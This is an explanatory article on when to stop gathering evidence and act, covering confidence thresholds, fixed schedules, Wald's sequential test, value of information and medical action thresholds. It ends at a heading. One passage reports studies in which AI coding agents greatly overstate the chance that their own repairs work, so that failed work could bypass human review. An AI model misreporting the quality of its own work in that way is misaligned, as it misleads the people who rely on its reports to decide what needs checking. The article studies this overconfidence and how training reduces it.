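# Deciding When to Act: Confidence Thresholds and Fixed Schedules

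## What does deciding when to act involve?

An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a rat or a computer program. When an agent chooses under uncertainty, it makes two decisions. It decides which option to take, such as whether to treat a patient or send them home. It also decides when to choose, because it can nearly always get more information by waiting. In everyday speech, "the decision" covers both.

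Statisticians have separated the question of when to stop gathering evidence from the question of what to choose since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis, in which the results so far determine how many observations to take. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, a decision rule consists of a time at which observation ends and a choice made at that time. The lecture notes *Sequential decision theory* (2003) call these the "stopping rule" and the "terminal decision rule". A stopping rule can be any rule for when to stop gathering evidence and decide, as long as it uses only what the agent has already seen. Neuroscientists make the same division. In *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, Gold and Shadlen (2007) separate the question of which hypothesis is true from the question of whether it is time to commit.

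Deciding when to stop observing is usually harder than choosing what to do afterward. Once observation ends, the best option tends to follow from the probabilities and the losses, so most of the mathematical work goes into finding the right time to stop. In an example from the lecture notes, a gambler pays one dollar per game and gets back two dollars on average, so playing the next game always looks like a good idea. But the prizes grow as the chances of winning them shrink, and the probability of ever winning, over an endless series of games, is at most 1%. A gambler who never quits almost certainly loses a dollar at a time forever. There is no best strategy, even though each bet is favorable on its own.

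### An alarm that is right 80% of the time

Suppose a fire alarm's sensor reads either "fire" or "no fire" every ten seconds. Each reading is right 80% of the time, and an error in one reading does not make an error in the next more likely. Before the first reading, fire and no fire are equally likely.

The sensor reads "fire" with probability 0.8 if there is a fire and 0.2 if there is none. A "fire" reading is therefore four times as probable when there is a fire, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the odds of fire by that ratio. One "fire" reading changes odds of 1 to 1 into 4 to 1, and a second makes them 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or 94%. A "no fire" reading divides the odds by four, so it cancels one "fire" reading. Only the difference between the number of "fire" and "no fire" readings matters, so two readings to none, three to one and twelve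 to ten all give a 94% probability of fire.

| Net readings on one side | Odds | Probability | Sum of log-likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 2.77 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 4.16 |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% | 5.55 |

The last column gives each observation's log-likelihood ratio, which most of the theory uses. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the observation's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. For a "fire" reading it is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and for a "no fire" reading it is about −1.39. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so an agent can keep one running total and add to it as independent observations come in.

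The even starting odds are wrong for fires. If only one suspicious moment in a hundred is a real fire, the odds start at 1 to 99, and two "fire" readings raise them to 16 to 99, a probability of 14%. Although the sensor is as accurate as before, the alarm now needs a lead of six readings for the probability of a fire to reach at least 94%.

Alan Turing's codebreakers at Bletchley Park did this arithmetic by hand during the Second World War, as Gold and Shadlen (2002) recount in *Banburismus and the Brain*. They needed to know whether two intercepted messages came from Enigma cipher machines in the same setting. Letters at the same position in the two messages matched about one time in 13 if the settings were the same, and one time in 26 if they differed. So each match doubled the odds of a common setting, and each mismatch cut them by about 4%. The codebreakers added up the logarithms of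 these factors and stopped when the total crossed an upper or lower barrier. They could then move on to another pair of messages. Given even starting odds, the height of the barrier alone determined how sure they were when they stopped. A hundredfold barrier, for example, meant odds of about 100 to 1. Wald independently developed the same procedure, now known as the sequential probability ratio test.

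### Stopping by evidence, by clock or by deadline

The alarm could use any of three kinds of stopping rule.

The alarm could use the evidence to decide when to stop, as the codebreakers did, and sound or stand down as soon as one side leads by two readings. That lead is a confidence threshold, the level of probability or accumulated evidence at which an agent stops gathering evidence and acts. The first two readings agree 68% of the time, and the alarm can then stop. Otherwise they cancel out, the odds return to 1 to 1, and the count starts again. About one run in 300 is still undecided after ten readings, but whenever the alarm does stop, its decision has a 94% chance of being correct.

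The alarm could instead always take five readings and go with the majority. This is a fixed schedule, a stopping rule that depends only on elapsed time or the number of steps. The majority of five readings is right 94.2% of the time, about as often as the threshold rule, which needs fewer readings on average. The schedule fixes the time and lets the confidence vary, while the threshold does the reverse. In just over half of all runs, the first three readings agree, so the last two cannot change the answer. In about a quarter of runs, the readings split three to two, and the alarm acts with only 80% confidence.

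The alarm could also stop by a deadline, after which a decision is worth less or nothing. Say the sprinklers are useless unless they start within 40 seconds, which leaves time for four readings. Unlike a fixed schedule, a deadline sets only the latest time to decide, so the alarm can keep its threshold and decide earlier when the evidence allows. But with a threshold of two and a limit of four readings, one run in ten reaches the limit with the readings tied, and the alarm has to guess. This lowers its overall accuracy to just under 90%.

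### Trading speed for accuracy

Waiting for more evidence reduces errors but takes time. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff. With a threshold of one, the alarm acts on a single reading and is right 80% of the time. With a threshold of two, it needs about three readings on average and is right 94% of the time, and with a threshold of three, it needs nearly five and is right 98.5% of the time. The first two extra readings add about fourteen points of accuracy and the next two add about four, which is the usual shape of the tradeoff. The best threshold depends on how harmful an error is compared with a delay. Standage, Wang and colleagues (2015) note in *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off* that hasty decisions are often poor, and that accurate ones do no good if they take too long.

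According to Heitz's 2014 review, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, the first evidence that this holds for human choices dates from 1911. The psychologist Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer, sorted the answers by how long they had taken, and found that accuracy varied with response time in an orderly way. Researchers have since found the tradeoff in monkeys, bumblebees and ants looking for a nest. In the models that now dominate the field, an animal or person balances speed and accuracy mainly by moving a threshold. Raising it gives random errors in the evidence more time to average out, so a short run of misleading evidence is less likely to lead to the wrong choice.

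*Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* (Xia, Maheu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which rats face a decision much like the alarm's. A rat pokes its nose into a port and then sees ten flashes a second, on its left or its right, each with a 75% chance of being on the side that holds a sugary reward. The rat can answer at any time within eight seconds. In more than 500,000 trials with 32 rats, most rats were right more often when they waited longer. But the median answer came after only 0.95 seconds, and average accuracy was about 76%, barely above the 75% a rat could get by following a single flash. The team then used a drug to activate noradrenaline-producing cells in the brainstem of nine rats that carried a receptor for it. The flashes were as reliable as before, but those rats traded speed for accuracy, and a standard model of evidence accumulation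 fitted the change as a higher threshold. The larger dose also had a small effect on control rats without the receptor, so the cells may not account for all of it.

### Free response and interrogation

In a laboratory experiment, either the participant or the experimenter can control when the participant answers. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, call these set-ups free response and interrogation. In free response, people answer when they are ready, so their errors and reaction times both vary. In interrogation, the experimenter shows the evidence for a set period and people answer on a signal. The alarm with a threshold is an example of free response, and the alarm that always takes five readings is an example of interrogation.

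The best strategy is defined differently in each set-up. Under interrogation, the time is given, and the best strategy is the one that makes the fewest errors. If both options are equally likely, that means adding up the log-likelihood ratios and picking whichever option is ahead when the signal comes. Under free response, the best strategy is the fastest of those with the same error rate. This is Wald's test, which keeps the same total but stops when it crosses a bound. An agent can therefore weigh evidence the same way in both cases, and only what makes it stop is different.

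Bogacz and colleagues treat free response and interrogation as the two ends of a continuum. Between them are tasks in which people may answer at any time before a cutoff, as in most real decisions. For example, a driver waiting to turn across traffic chooses when to go but can't wait indefinitely, because other cars are waiting behind.

Experimenters have tested monkeys on the same task with fixed viewing times and with the monkeys free to choose when to answer. The monkeys watch a field of moving dots and report the direction in which some of them drift. When the experimenter controls the viewing time, Gold and Shadlen report in their 2007 review, the monkeys' sensitivity improves roughly with the square root of that time, as expected if they keep adding up independent samples. When the monkeys choose when to answer, they take longer over weaker motion. Brain cells tied to the chosen target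 then reach about the same firing rate some 70 milliseconds before the eye movement that gives the answer, whether the monkey took 400 milliseconds or 900, as they would if the brain used a threshold.

Participants in the interrogation set-up still have some control over when they stop gathering evidence. According to *Neural integrators for decision making*, participants in fixed-duration tasks may reach an internal bound early, ignore later evidence, and wait for the signal to report their answer. Their behaviour alone does not reveal this, but *Multiple decisions about one object involve parallel sensory acquisition* suggests detecting it by disturbing the stimulus partway through. Requiring people to view a stimulus for a fixed time therefore does not guarantee that they use all the evidence shown.

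### When the confidence is wrong

The alarm's 94% assumes that each reading is right 80% of the time. Suppose the manufacturer was optimistic and the true figure is 60%. Each reading should then multiply the odds by only 1.5. The alarm still stops at a lead of two and reports 94%, but it is right 69% of the time. It would need a lead of seven to reach 94%. If the sensor is instead right 95% of the time, one reading is enough, and the alarm wastes time waiting for another.

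Calibration is the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days sees rain on about seventy of them. Without calibration, a confidence threshold triggers action at the wrong time because the agent compares an inaccurate confidence estimate with the threshold, and it cannot detect the error from its own confidence estimates.

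Software that acts on its own must decide at every step whether to continue, check again or hand the matter to a person. If it is overconfident, it will continue when it should have asked, often before anyone has reviewed its work.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured how inflated that confidence can be. They gave 100 difficult software repairs to coding agents running on three models that were current at the start of 2026, then had the same model inspect each finished repair and estimate the chance that it worked. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but only 22% of its repairs worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% and 35% of its repairs worked, while Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% and 27% worked. If a company accepted every repair rated at 70% or more and sent the rest to an engineer, the engineer would never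 see 72% of the three models' failed repairs. Instructing the reviewing model to look for bugs lowered that share to 45%, which is still too high to leave the model unsupervised.

Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence estimates after the fact removed nearly all of the calibration error. But rescaling does not help separate good repairs from bad ones, and the original estimates barely did so. A successful repair received a higher estimate than a failed one 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For a threshold to be useful, confidence also has to rise and fall with the actual chance of success. An agent that answers "35%" to every task is perfectly calibrated if 35% of its attempts succeed, but a threshold cannot use that answer to choose which tasks to act on.

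Training can help with both. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model doing simulated household chores to state, at each step, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward was one minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. This formula gives the highest average reward for stating the true probability. If the true chance is 30%, an agent that states 30% gets 0.79 on average, and one that states 90% gets 0.43. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model completed no fewer chores. Most of the improvement came from identifying, from the first step, which chores were too hard. The trained model was much worse at telling failing attempts from successful ones at the same chore, which an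 agent must do to decide whether to stop halfway.

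## How sure should an agent be before it acts?

Suppose an agent's probabilities are well calibrated and no more evidence is coming. A company's security program estimates a probability p that an intruder controls a server, and must either shut the server down or leave it running. Shutting down a clean server costs C1 in lost business, leaving a compromised one running costs C2, and a correct choice costs nothing.

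Shutting the server down is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C1. Leaving it running has an expected loss of p × C2. Shutting down is therefore better when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, which rearranges to

p > C1/(C1 + C2).

If C1 is 30 and C2 is 10, the threshold is 30/40, or 75%, so the program should act when a break-in is more than three times as likely as no break-in. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 3 and 1 give the same threshold.

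An agent that follows this rule will sometimes act on something it thinks is probably false. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule for computer programs that sort cases into classes, and uses credit card fraud as an example. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

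Odds are easy to confuse with probabilities. In a loan example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, accepting a bad customer costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. A comment in the code gives the theoretical threshold as 1/5 and cites Elkan. But 1 to 5 is the odds, and Elkan's formula gives a probability of 1/6. The comment adds that the formula only works if the model is calibrated, a condition that matters more in practice.

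### Reversible actions need less confidence

C1 measures the harm a wrong action does before someone undoes it. If staff can restore a wrongly shut-down server within minutes, C1 might be 2 instead of 30, and the threshold falls from 75% to 17%. But staff can only reverse the mistakes they notice. If they catch half of the wrong shutdowns and C1 is the full 30 for the other half, C1 averages 16 and the threshold rises to 62%.

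Waiting can also do irreversible harm, since a later shutdown can't undo the damage once an intruder has copied the customer database. If that raises C2 from 10 to 90, the threshold is 25% even when the loss from a wrong shutdown is the full 30.

### Doctors ask for more confidence than the formula does

Doctors face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. The formula also gives a lower threshold for malaria than for cancer.

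Calculated thresholds can be far from the ones people say they use, however. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and of the drugs put the threshold at a 2–3% probability of TB, while most doctors say they would not treat below 20–50%. In one study, 28 health workers in Rwanda gave an average threshold of 52.5%, but the threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8%.

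The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to cause harm than to allow it. At a probability of 2.8%, a doctor would treat about 35 people without tuberculosis for every person who has it. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors count a death from unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. Adding cost and regret to the Rwandan calculation raised the threshold to 11.9%, closing only a small part of the gap. The rest may come from the doctors' values or from the difficulty of combining several small probabilities in their heads. The formula cannot settle which, because it takes a judgment of how bad each error is as an input.

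### When the agent can buy more evidence

In the server example, an unnecessary shutdown has a loss of 30 and leaving the server running during a break-in has a loss of 10. Now the program can also run a scan before it decides. If it has to choose without the scan, it should shut the server down, because the 80% probability of a break-in is above the threshold. The expected loss is 20% of 30, or 6, for shutting down and 80% of 10, or 8, for leaving the server running.

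The scan is 90% accurate, whether or not there is an intruder. There are two likely ways for things to go:

- **The scan finds an intruder (74% of the time).** The probability of a break-in rises to 97%, and the program shuts the server down. The server is clean after all in 2% of all cases, which adds 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 to the expected loss.
- **The scan finds nothing (26% of the time).** The probability falls to 31%, and the program leaves the server running. An intruder is there after all in 8% of all cases, which adds 0.08 × 10 = 0.8.

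The expected loss with the scan is 1.4, which is 4.6 lower than without it. The program should therefore wait for the scan if the scan and the delay together add less than 4.6 to the loss. This reduction of 4.6 is the value of information, which is how much another observation is expected to improve the decision, before subtracting any loss from obtaining it. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* likewise define the value of an experiment as the most an agent should give up to run it.

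An agent can be confident enough to act now and still do better by looking further. The 75% threshold determines what the program should do once it has stopped looking. Whether it should stop depends on how accurate the scan is and how much loss the scan itself adds. If the program follows the scan's result, its expected loss is 3 − 2p plus that added loss. Comparing this total with the expected loss from each immediate choice gives the range of probabilities in which a single scan is worth running.

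| Cost of the scan | Leave running without a scan below | Shut down without a scan above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 96.4% |
| 0.5 | 29.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 | 41.7% | 89.3% |
| 4.6 | 63.3% | 80% |
| 6 | 75% | 75% |

The scan's value peaks at 6 when the probability is exactly 75% and the two choices are equally good. Below 25% or above 96.4%, even a free scan is useless because its result wouldn't change the decision. At 98%, for example, a scan that finds nothing lowers the probability to 84%, and the program would still shut the server down.

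### Free evidence and Good's theorem

It follows that, before its cost, a scan can be worth nothing but can't have negative value. The British statistician I. J. Good proved this in general in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a gambler should prefer a horse's chance of winning calculated from a lot of evidence to a different figure calculated from a little, if both calculations are correct.

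Good's answer is that a gambler who looks first can choose a different bet for each thing they might learn, instead of one bet for all of them. In the server example, shutting the server down without scanning loses 0.6 on average from the cases where a scan would have found an intruder, and 5.4 from the cases where it would have found nothing. A program that scans first can still shut the server down in the first set of cases and switch in the second, which reduces the loss there from 5.4 to 0.8. Switching is optional, so the program that scans can always do at least as well. In mathematical terms, the average of the maxima is never less than the maximum of the averages. The two are equal only if the same choice is best whatever the evidence turns out to be.

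The theorem is about expected results, so evidence can still mislead in a particular case. In 8% of cases the scan misses a real intruder and prevents a correct shutdown. In 18% of cases it prevents a wrong shutdown, and a wrong shutdown is three times as bad as failing to stop a real intruder.

The proof also needs some assumptions, which Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking must not change what the agent is looking at. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. A scan that alerts the intruder has the same problem. The agent must also expect to update its probabilities correctly and then choose the best option. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds cases where the knowledge itself makes the agent worse off. For example, someone choosing between a crime novel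 and a biography may prefer the novel, but reading a plot summary first would spoil it. Most of these exceptions are easy to recognise, and none affects an ordinary test that doesn't change its subject.

Skyrms shows that the theorem covers thinking as well as observing. An agent with no new data may still expect its beliefs to change as it thinks. If it regards that change as learning, so that its present probability equals the average it expects after thinking, then thinking that uses no time or other resources can't make the decision worse in expectation.

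Always taking free evidence is a bad policy, because if there is always more of it and the agent can always postpone the decision, the agent will never act. Good's theorem compares deciding now with learning something and then deciding, so it doesn't apply to an agent that never stops learning. Skyrms concludes that a strategy for deliberating has to be judged as a whole, including the chance that it never ends in a decision.

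### Working backward from the last observation

In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949), Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick worked out how to judge such strategies. At each stage, an agent can either stop and choose an action or pay for another observation. Their method, now known as backward induction, starts at the last possible observation, where the choice is simple, and works back to the first. According to the textbook chapter *Stopping*, this method became the basis of dynamic programming, a standard way of solving multi-stage problems.

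Suppose the program can run up to two scans, each of which adds 0.5 to the loss. According to the table, when one scan is left, the program should use it if the probability of an intruder is between 29.2% and 94.6%. The probability starts at 80%. If the first scan finds an intruder, the probability rises to 97.3%, which is above the range, so the program shuts the server down. If the first scan finds nothing, the probability falls to 30.8%, which is just inside the range, so the program scans again. The expected total loss, including the scans, is 1.85, compared with 1.9 if only one scan is available.

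If the program can run as many scans as it likes, the expected loss falls to about 1.4, and the best stopping point changes. At 97.3%, one more scan can't change the decision on its own, because even if it finds nothing, the probability only drops back to 80% and the program still shuts the server down. But two scans in a row that find nothing would change the decision, and that possibility is just enough to justify scanning again. The program should therefore continue at 97.3% and stop after another positive scan, at 99.7%. An agent that only considers the value of the next observation can stop too early.

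When an agent chooses between two hypotheses using independent observations that each cost the same, the optimal rule is always to keep observing while the probability of the first hypothesis is between a lower and an upper bound. This is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, with the bounds set by the costs. If the number of observations is limited, the bounds move closer together as the limit approaches.

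The program still uses the 75% threshold to choose what to do when it stops. Parmigiani (2012) notes in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* that, given the same data, the best choice does not depend on why the agent stopped.

Doctors use a similar pair of bounds to decide when to order a test. In one study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, researchers gave doctors hypothetical cases of patients who had HIV and might have tuberculosis, and inferred the treatment threshold from their choices. For a stable hospital patient, the doctors treated once the probability of tuberculosis reached about 80%. If a rapid genetic test is available, the doctor should do nothing below 8%, test between 8% and 97%, and treat above 97%. For an unstable patient, the treatment threshold without the test was only 3.4%, and with it the doctor should test between 0.08% and 23%.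 So a doctor who thinks there is a 30% chance of tuberculosis should test the stable patient and treat the unstable one immediately. These testing ranges assume the test is free and harmless, and they shrink if it isn't.

### Stopping when more thought won't change the answer

Often nobody knows how accurate the next piece of evidence will be. Someone choosing a career can read more, ask around or think for another month, without knowing how much any of it will help. Gregory Lewis discusses decisions like these in the essay *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*.

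A natural approach is to decide once you are confident enough, say 90% sure for an important choice. Lewis objects that this rule would keep some people thinking forever, because they will stay at 60% no matter how long they think. He would have them stop when their judgement is resilient, meaning that they don't expect further thought to change it much.

Lewis gives the example of a person who is 60% sure they should go to medical school. They expect a year of reflection to move that figure by about 20 points, which gives a 30% chance that they will change their mind, so the year may be worth taking. If they take it and end up at 58%, but expect another year to move the figure by only 5 points, the chance that another year would change their mind is only 6%. Lewis thinks they should then go ahead, even though they are slightly less sure than before.

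Calculating the value of information leads to the same answer. If going to medical school by mistake and wrongly staying away are equally bad, then on Lewis's figures the first year of reflection is worth about 9% as much as avoiding a wrong choice, and the second about a quarter of 1%. Few people would give up a second year for that. Lewis describes the decision to stop in the same way, as a comparison between the benefit of a more accurate choice and the benefit of an earlier one.

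But resilience alone leaves out how the judgement compares with the threshold and how large the stakes are, both of which the calculation includes. The server's 98% isn't very resilient, since one scan can lower it to 84%, but the scan is useless because the program would shut the server down either way. A judgement that might move by only two points is worth refining if it sits right at the threshold and a mistake would cost millions. So "resilient enough" has to mean that the agent doesn't expect more evidence to change its choice, or that the change wouldn't be worth the wait.

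If further thought can't raise confidence, a rule that requires 90% confidence fails because the agent never stops thinking. Under both Lewis's rule and the value of information, the agent should stop and act on what it has. If the program is stuck at 80% confidence that there is an intruder, it should shut the server down, and if it is stuck at 60%, it should leave the server running. Lewis's advice to go with your best guess needs some care here, because at 60% the best guess is that there is an intruder, but the best action is to do nothing. His own examples avoid this problem because the 60% is the probability that medical school is the right choice, all things considered, which already takes the downsides into account.

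The decision is harder when the agent's judgement hasn't changed but still might. Suppose a technician can search the server's logs. Each hour, there is a 10% chance of finding out for certain whether there was a break-in, and otherwise the search reveals nothing. If the probability of a break-in is 80%, acting now has an expected loss of 6, so an hour of searching reduces the expected loss by 0.6. If that hour also adds a loss of 0.3, the technician should search. After a fruitless hour the probability is still 80%, so the same reasoning applies to every later hour. *Sequential Decisions* works through a problem of this type and shows that the best rule is to continue until the answer turns up, however long it takes. On average, the search takes ten hours and adds a total loss of 3.

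Lewis suggests estimating resilience by how much your confidence has moved as you deliberated. The technician's confidence hasn't moved after twenty fruitless hours, so by this measure they should stop, which would be a mistake. Lewis's definition of resilience avoids this mistake because it concerns expected future changes in confidence, not past ones.

In practice, the technician is unlikely to be sure that the logs contain the answer. If they start out 90% sure, each hour without a result makes it a little more likely that someone has wiped the logs, and after 21 hours another hour is no longer worth 0.3. The probability of a break-in stays at 80% throughout, but the chance of learning anything more falls, and the agent needs to keep track of that chance.

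The track record is more useful for a person whose opinion keeps swinging, from 70% one morning to 40% that evening. Lewis recommends deciding once the swings have stopped getting smaller. Skyrms supports this by arguing that if each change of mind were real learning, the probabilities would almost certainly settle eventually. Someone whose opinion swings forever isn't learning from the extra thought, so Good's theorem gives them no reason to continue.

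Lewis's test is also much easier to use, because you only have to remember whether the last month of thinking changed your mind. To calculate the value of another month, you would have to list the conclusions you might reach and how likely each one is, which can be as hard as the original question. For choices that can be undone, he also suggests trying an option instead of thinking about it for longer. A trial can provide evidence that no amount of thought would, and the agent doesn't need much confidence to start because the trial is easy to reverse.

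### Believing something and acting on it

Philosophers have a separate debate about how confident a person has to be to *believe* something. On the threshold view, also called the Lockean thesis, you believe a claim when your degree of confidence in it, or credence, is high enough, for example above 90%. This view faces the lottery paradox. In a large enough lottery, you can be more than 90% sure that any given ticket will lose, so you believe that every one of them will lose, while also believing that one will win.

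The cost-ratio rule shows that the threshold for belief can't also be the threshold for action. The bank refuses a $1,000 payment that it believes is legitimate. The program that is 80% sure of a break-in should shut the server down if a mistaken shutdown costs 30 and leave it running if one costs 50, though its belief is the same in both cases. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that the threshold view throws away good information, as Wheeler (2014) describes in *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief*. An agent that only records "there is an intruder" can no longer tell whether it was 80% or 99% sure.

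Some philosophers respond by letting the threshold for belief depend on the stakes. Huang (2022), in *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations*, gives the example of someone who believes that the Toronto metro starts running at 6 a.m. but checks the timetable when they have an 8 a.m. flight to catch. Although they have no new reason to doubt the time, the need to check suggests that they no longer simply believe it.

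The value of information explains this without any change of belief. If you are 99% sure of the timetable and missing the flight would cost $500, checking is worth up to $5, and it takes a minute. On an ordinary day, being wrong means waiting a few minutes, so checking isn't worth the trouble. On this account, belief is closer to the bounds at which an agent stops looking than to the 75% threshold for acting. Weatherson (2024) defends a similar view in the chapter *Belief*, where to believe something is to take it to be settled, with exceptions for special cases such as high stakes. In *Rationality*, another chapter of the same book, a rational agent drops a belief when being wrong would be too harmful or reopening the question would take too little effort. The same two quantities determine whether another observation is worth making.

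Huang tested several versions of the threshold view by simulating doctors who treat a patient as soon as they believe a diagnosis. Each doctor had up to 100 steps to identify one of 5 to 15 diseases, with a new test result at every step, while the patient's risk of death rose. Most of the doctors acted at around 90% confidence. Doctors who had to rule out every alternative they were considering did much worse than the others in every setting, and in 75% of runs they never made a diagnosis. Huang points out that the simulated test results work like coin flips, which rarely rule out a disease completely. An agent that insists on certainty may do better with evidence that can settle the question, such as the technician's log search.

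Some simulated doctors raised their threshold when the stakes were higher, meaning more patients had the same disease, and lowered it when the stakes were lower. On the difficult problems, they did worse in high-stakes cases than doctors who ignored the stakes, but better in low-stakes cases. The cost-ratio rule may explain this. Having five patients instead of one multiplies the harm from a wrong treatment by five, but it does the same to the harm from delay, so the best threshold doesn't change. High stakes justify more caution only when they make a wrong action more harmful relative to waiting.

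## How much does a confidence threshold save over a fixed schedule?

With the 80% sensor, the fire alarm is wrong about as often using a threshold of two (5.9%) as using a fixed schedule of five readings (5.8%). But the threshold takes only 2.9 readings on average, about 41% fewer.

Part of this saving doesn't require a threshold. An alarm that takes a majority vote over five readings can stop once three of them agree, which gives the same decisions as the full schedule with 3.6 readings on average. The threshold saves another 0.7 readings by taking more only when they are likely enough to change the decision. It stops at two to none, because three more readings would reverse the majority only about 4% of the time. It continues at two to two, where the majority rule would let a single reading decide.

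The saving grows as the alarm becomes more accurate.

| Lead needed to stop | Error rate | Average readings | Fixed schedule with a similar error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 1 reading (20%) |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 | 5 readings (5.8%) |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 | 9 readings (2.0%) or 11 (1.2%) |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.6 | 15 readings (0.4%) |

The drawback of a threshold is that nobody knows in advance how long a decision will take. With a threshold of two, about 10% of cases need six or more readings, which is more than the fixed schedule uses, and 1% need ten or more. A high enough cap on the number of readings can remove the longest runs with little added error. If the alarm picks at random whenever it is still tied after ten readings, its error rate rises only from 5.9% to 6.0%.

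### The Navy's thousand firings

Factory inspectors used a simple version of this idea before the Second World War. Peter Armitage's encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes a 1929 scheme by Dodge and Romig for checking batches of goods, in which the inspector took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. Bartky extended it to many stages in 1943.

The general theory came out of a problem in weapons testing, and QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes Friedman's account of it. The US Navy fired two projectile designs in pairs and recorded which did better in each round. The standard method was to fix the number of rounds in advance, say 1,000, and prefer a design that won more than 53% of them. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that this could be wasteful, since an experienced officer would often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was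 obviously better.

Schuyler made this point to W. Allen Wallis, who directed the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team at Columbia University. Wallis and Friedman made some progress, then decided that the problem needed a stronger mathematician and took it to Wald, a member of the same group. In Wallis's recollection, reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wald was noncommittal at first. The next day he phoned to say that the idea made sense, but he suspected that such tests would be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that they were more powerful and that he could explain how to build them. Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

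Stopping early could have saved Schuyler many of the Navy's 1,000 rounds. If the better design wins 53% of rounds, firing all 1,000 and choosing the design with more wins picks the worse one about 2.9% of the time. Stopping when one design is 30 wins ahead picks the worse one 2.6% of the time and takes about 470 rounds on average. If the better design wins 60% of rounds, the obvious case Schuyler had in mind, the same rule stops after about 150.

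In Britain, Barnard was working on similar problems and, as Armitage recounts, noticed that sequential inspection closely resembles a game of chance. The alarm is like a game in which two players start with two coins each, and the loser of each round gives the other player one coin. The game ends when one player has no coins left. Mathematicians solved such games in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and some of their solutions apply directly to sequential tests.

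### How the sequential probability ratio test works

Like the codebreakers' procedure, Wald's test starts from zero and adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total reaches an upper or a lower bound. The user sets the bounds by choosing two error rates: a, the chance of a false alarm when there is no fire, and b, the chance of missing a fire. The alarm sounds if the total reaches log((1 − b)/a), and the test ends without an alarm if it reaches log(b/(1 − a)).

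*Sequential probability ratio test*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, sets out a short argument for the bounds. Let B be the upper bound on the likelihood ratio. Every sequence of readings that ends at this bound is at least B times as probable with a fire as without one. The alarm sounds with probability 1 − b when there is a fire and with probability a when there is none, so adding up these sequences gives 1 − b ≥ Ba. B can therefore be at most (1 − b)/a, and the same reasoning gives the lower bound. The bounds depend only on the two error rates, so they are the same for fire alarms and projectiles. A fixed schedule, however, has to be longer if each observation carries less information.

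The average number of observations is the average total at stopping divided by the average amount that one observation adds. When there is a fire, each reading raises the alarm's total by 0.83 on average. With a threshold of two, the total stops at 2.77 in 16 of 17 cases and at −2.77 in the other, for an average of 2.45. The alarm therefore takes 2.45 / 0.83 = 2.9 readings on average.

### Overshooting the bound

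Wald's bounds are exact only if the total lands on them. Usually it jumps past, and the test collects more evidence than the user asked for. If the alarm's owner asks for 5% errors of each kind, the upper bound is log 19, or 2.94. A lead of two readings gives only 2.77, so the alarm needs a lead of three. Its error rate is then 1.5%, and it takes 4.8 readings on average, compared with 2.9 for a lead of two. In a QuantEcon simulation with very informative single observations, the error rates were 1.2% and 2.2%, against targets of 5% and 10%.

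Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's bounds limit only the sum of the two error rates. With targets of 5% for false alarms and 10% for misses, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 5.6%. The slightly wider bounds log(1/a) and log(b), where a and b are the two targets, keep each error rate within its target. To recover some of the evidence wasted by overshoot, Fischer and Ramdas multiply each observation's likelihood ratio by the largest factor that preserves the error guarantee. Their test never stops later than the one with the wider bounds, and in their simulations it took fewer observations than Wald's original test.

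### No other rule is faster on average

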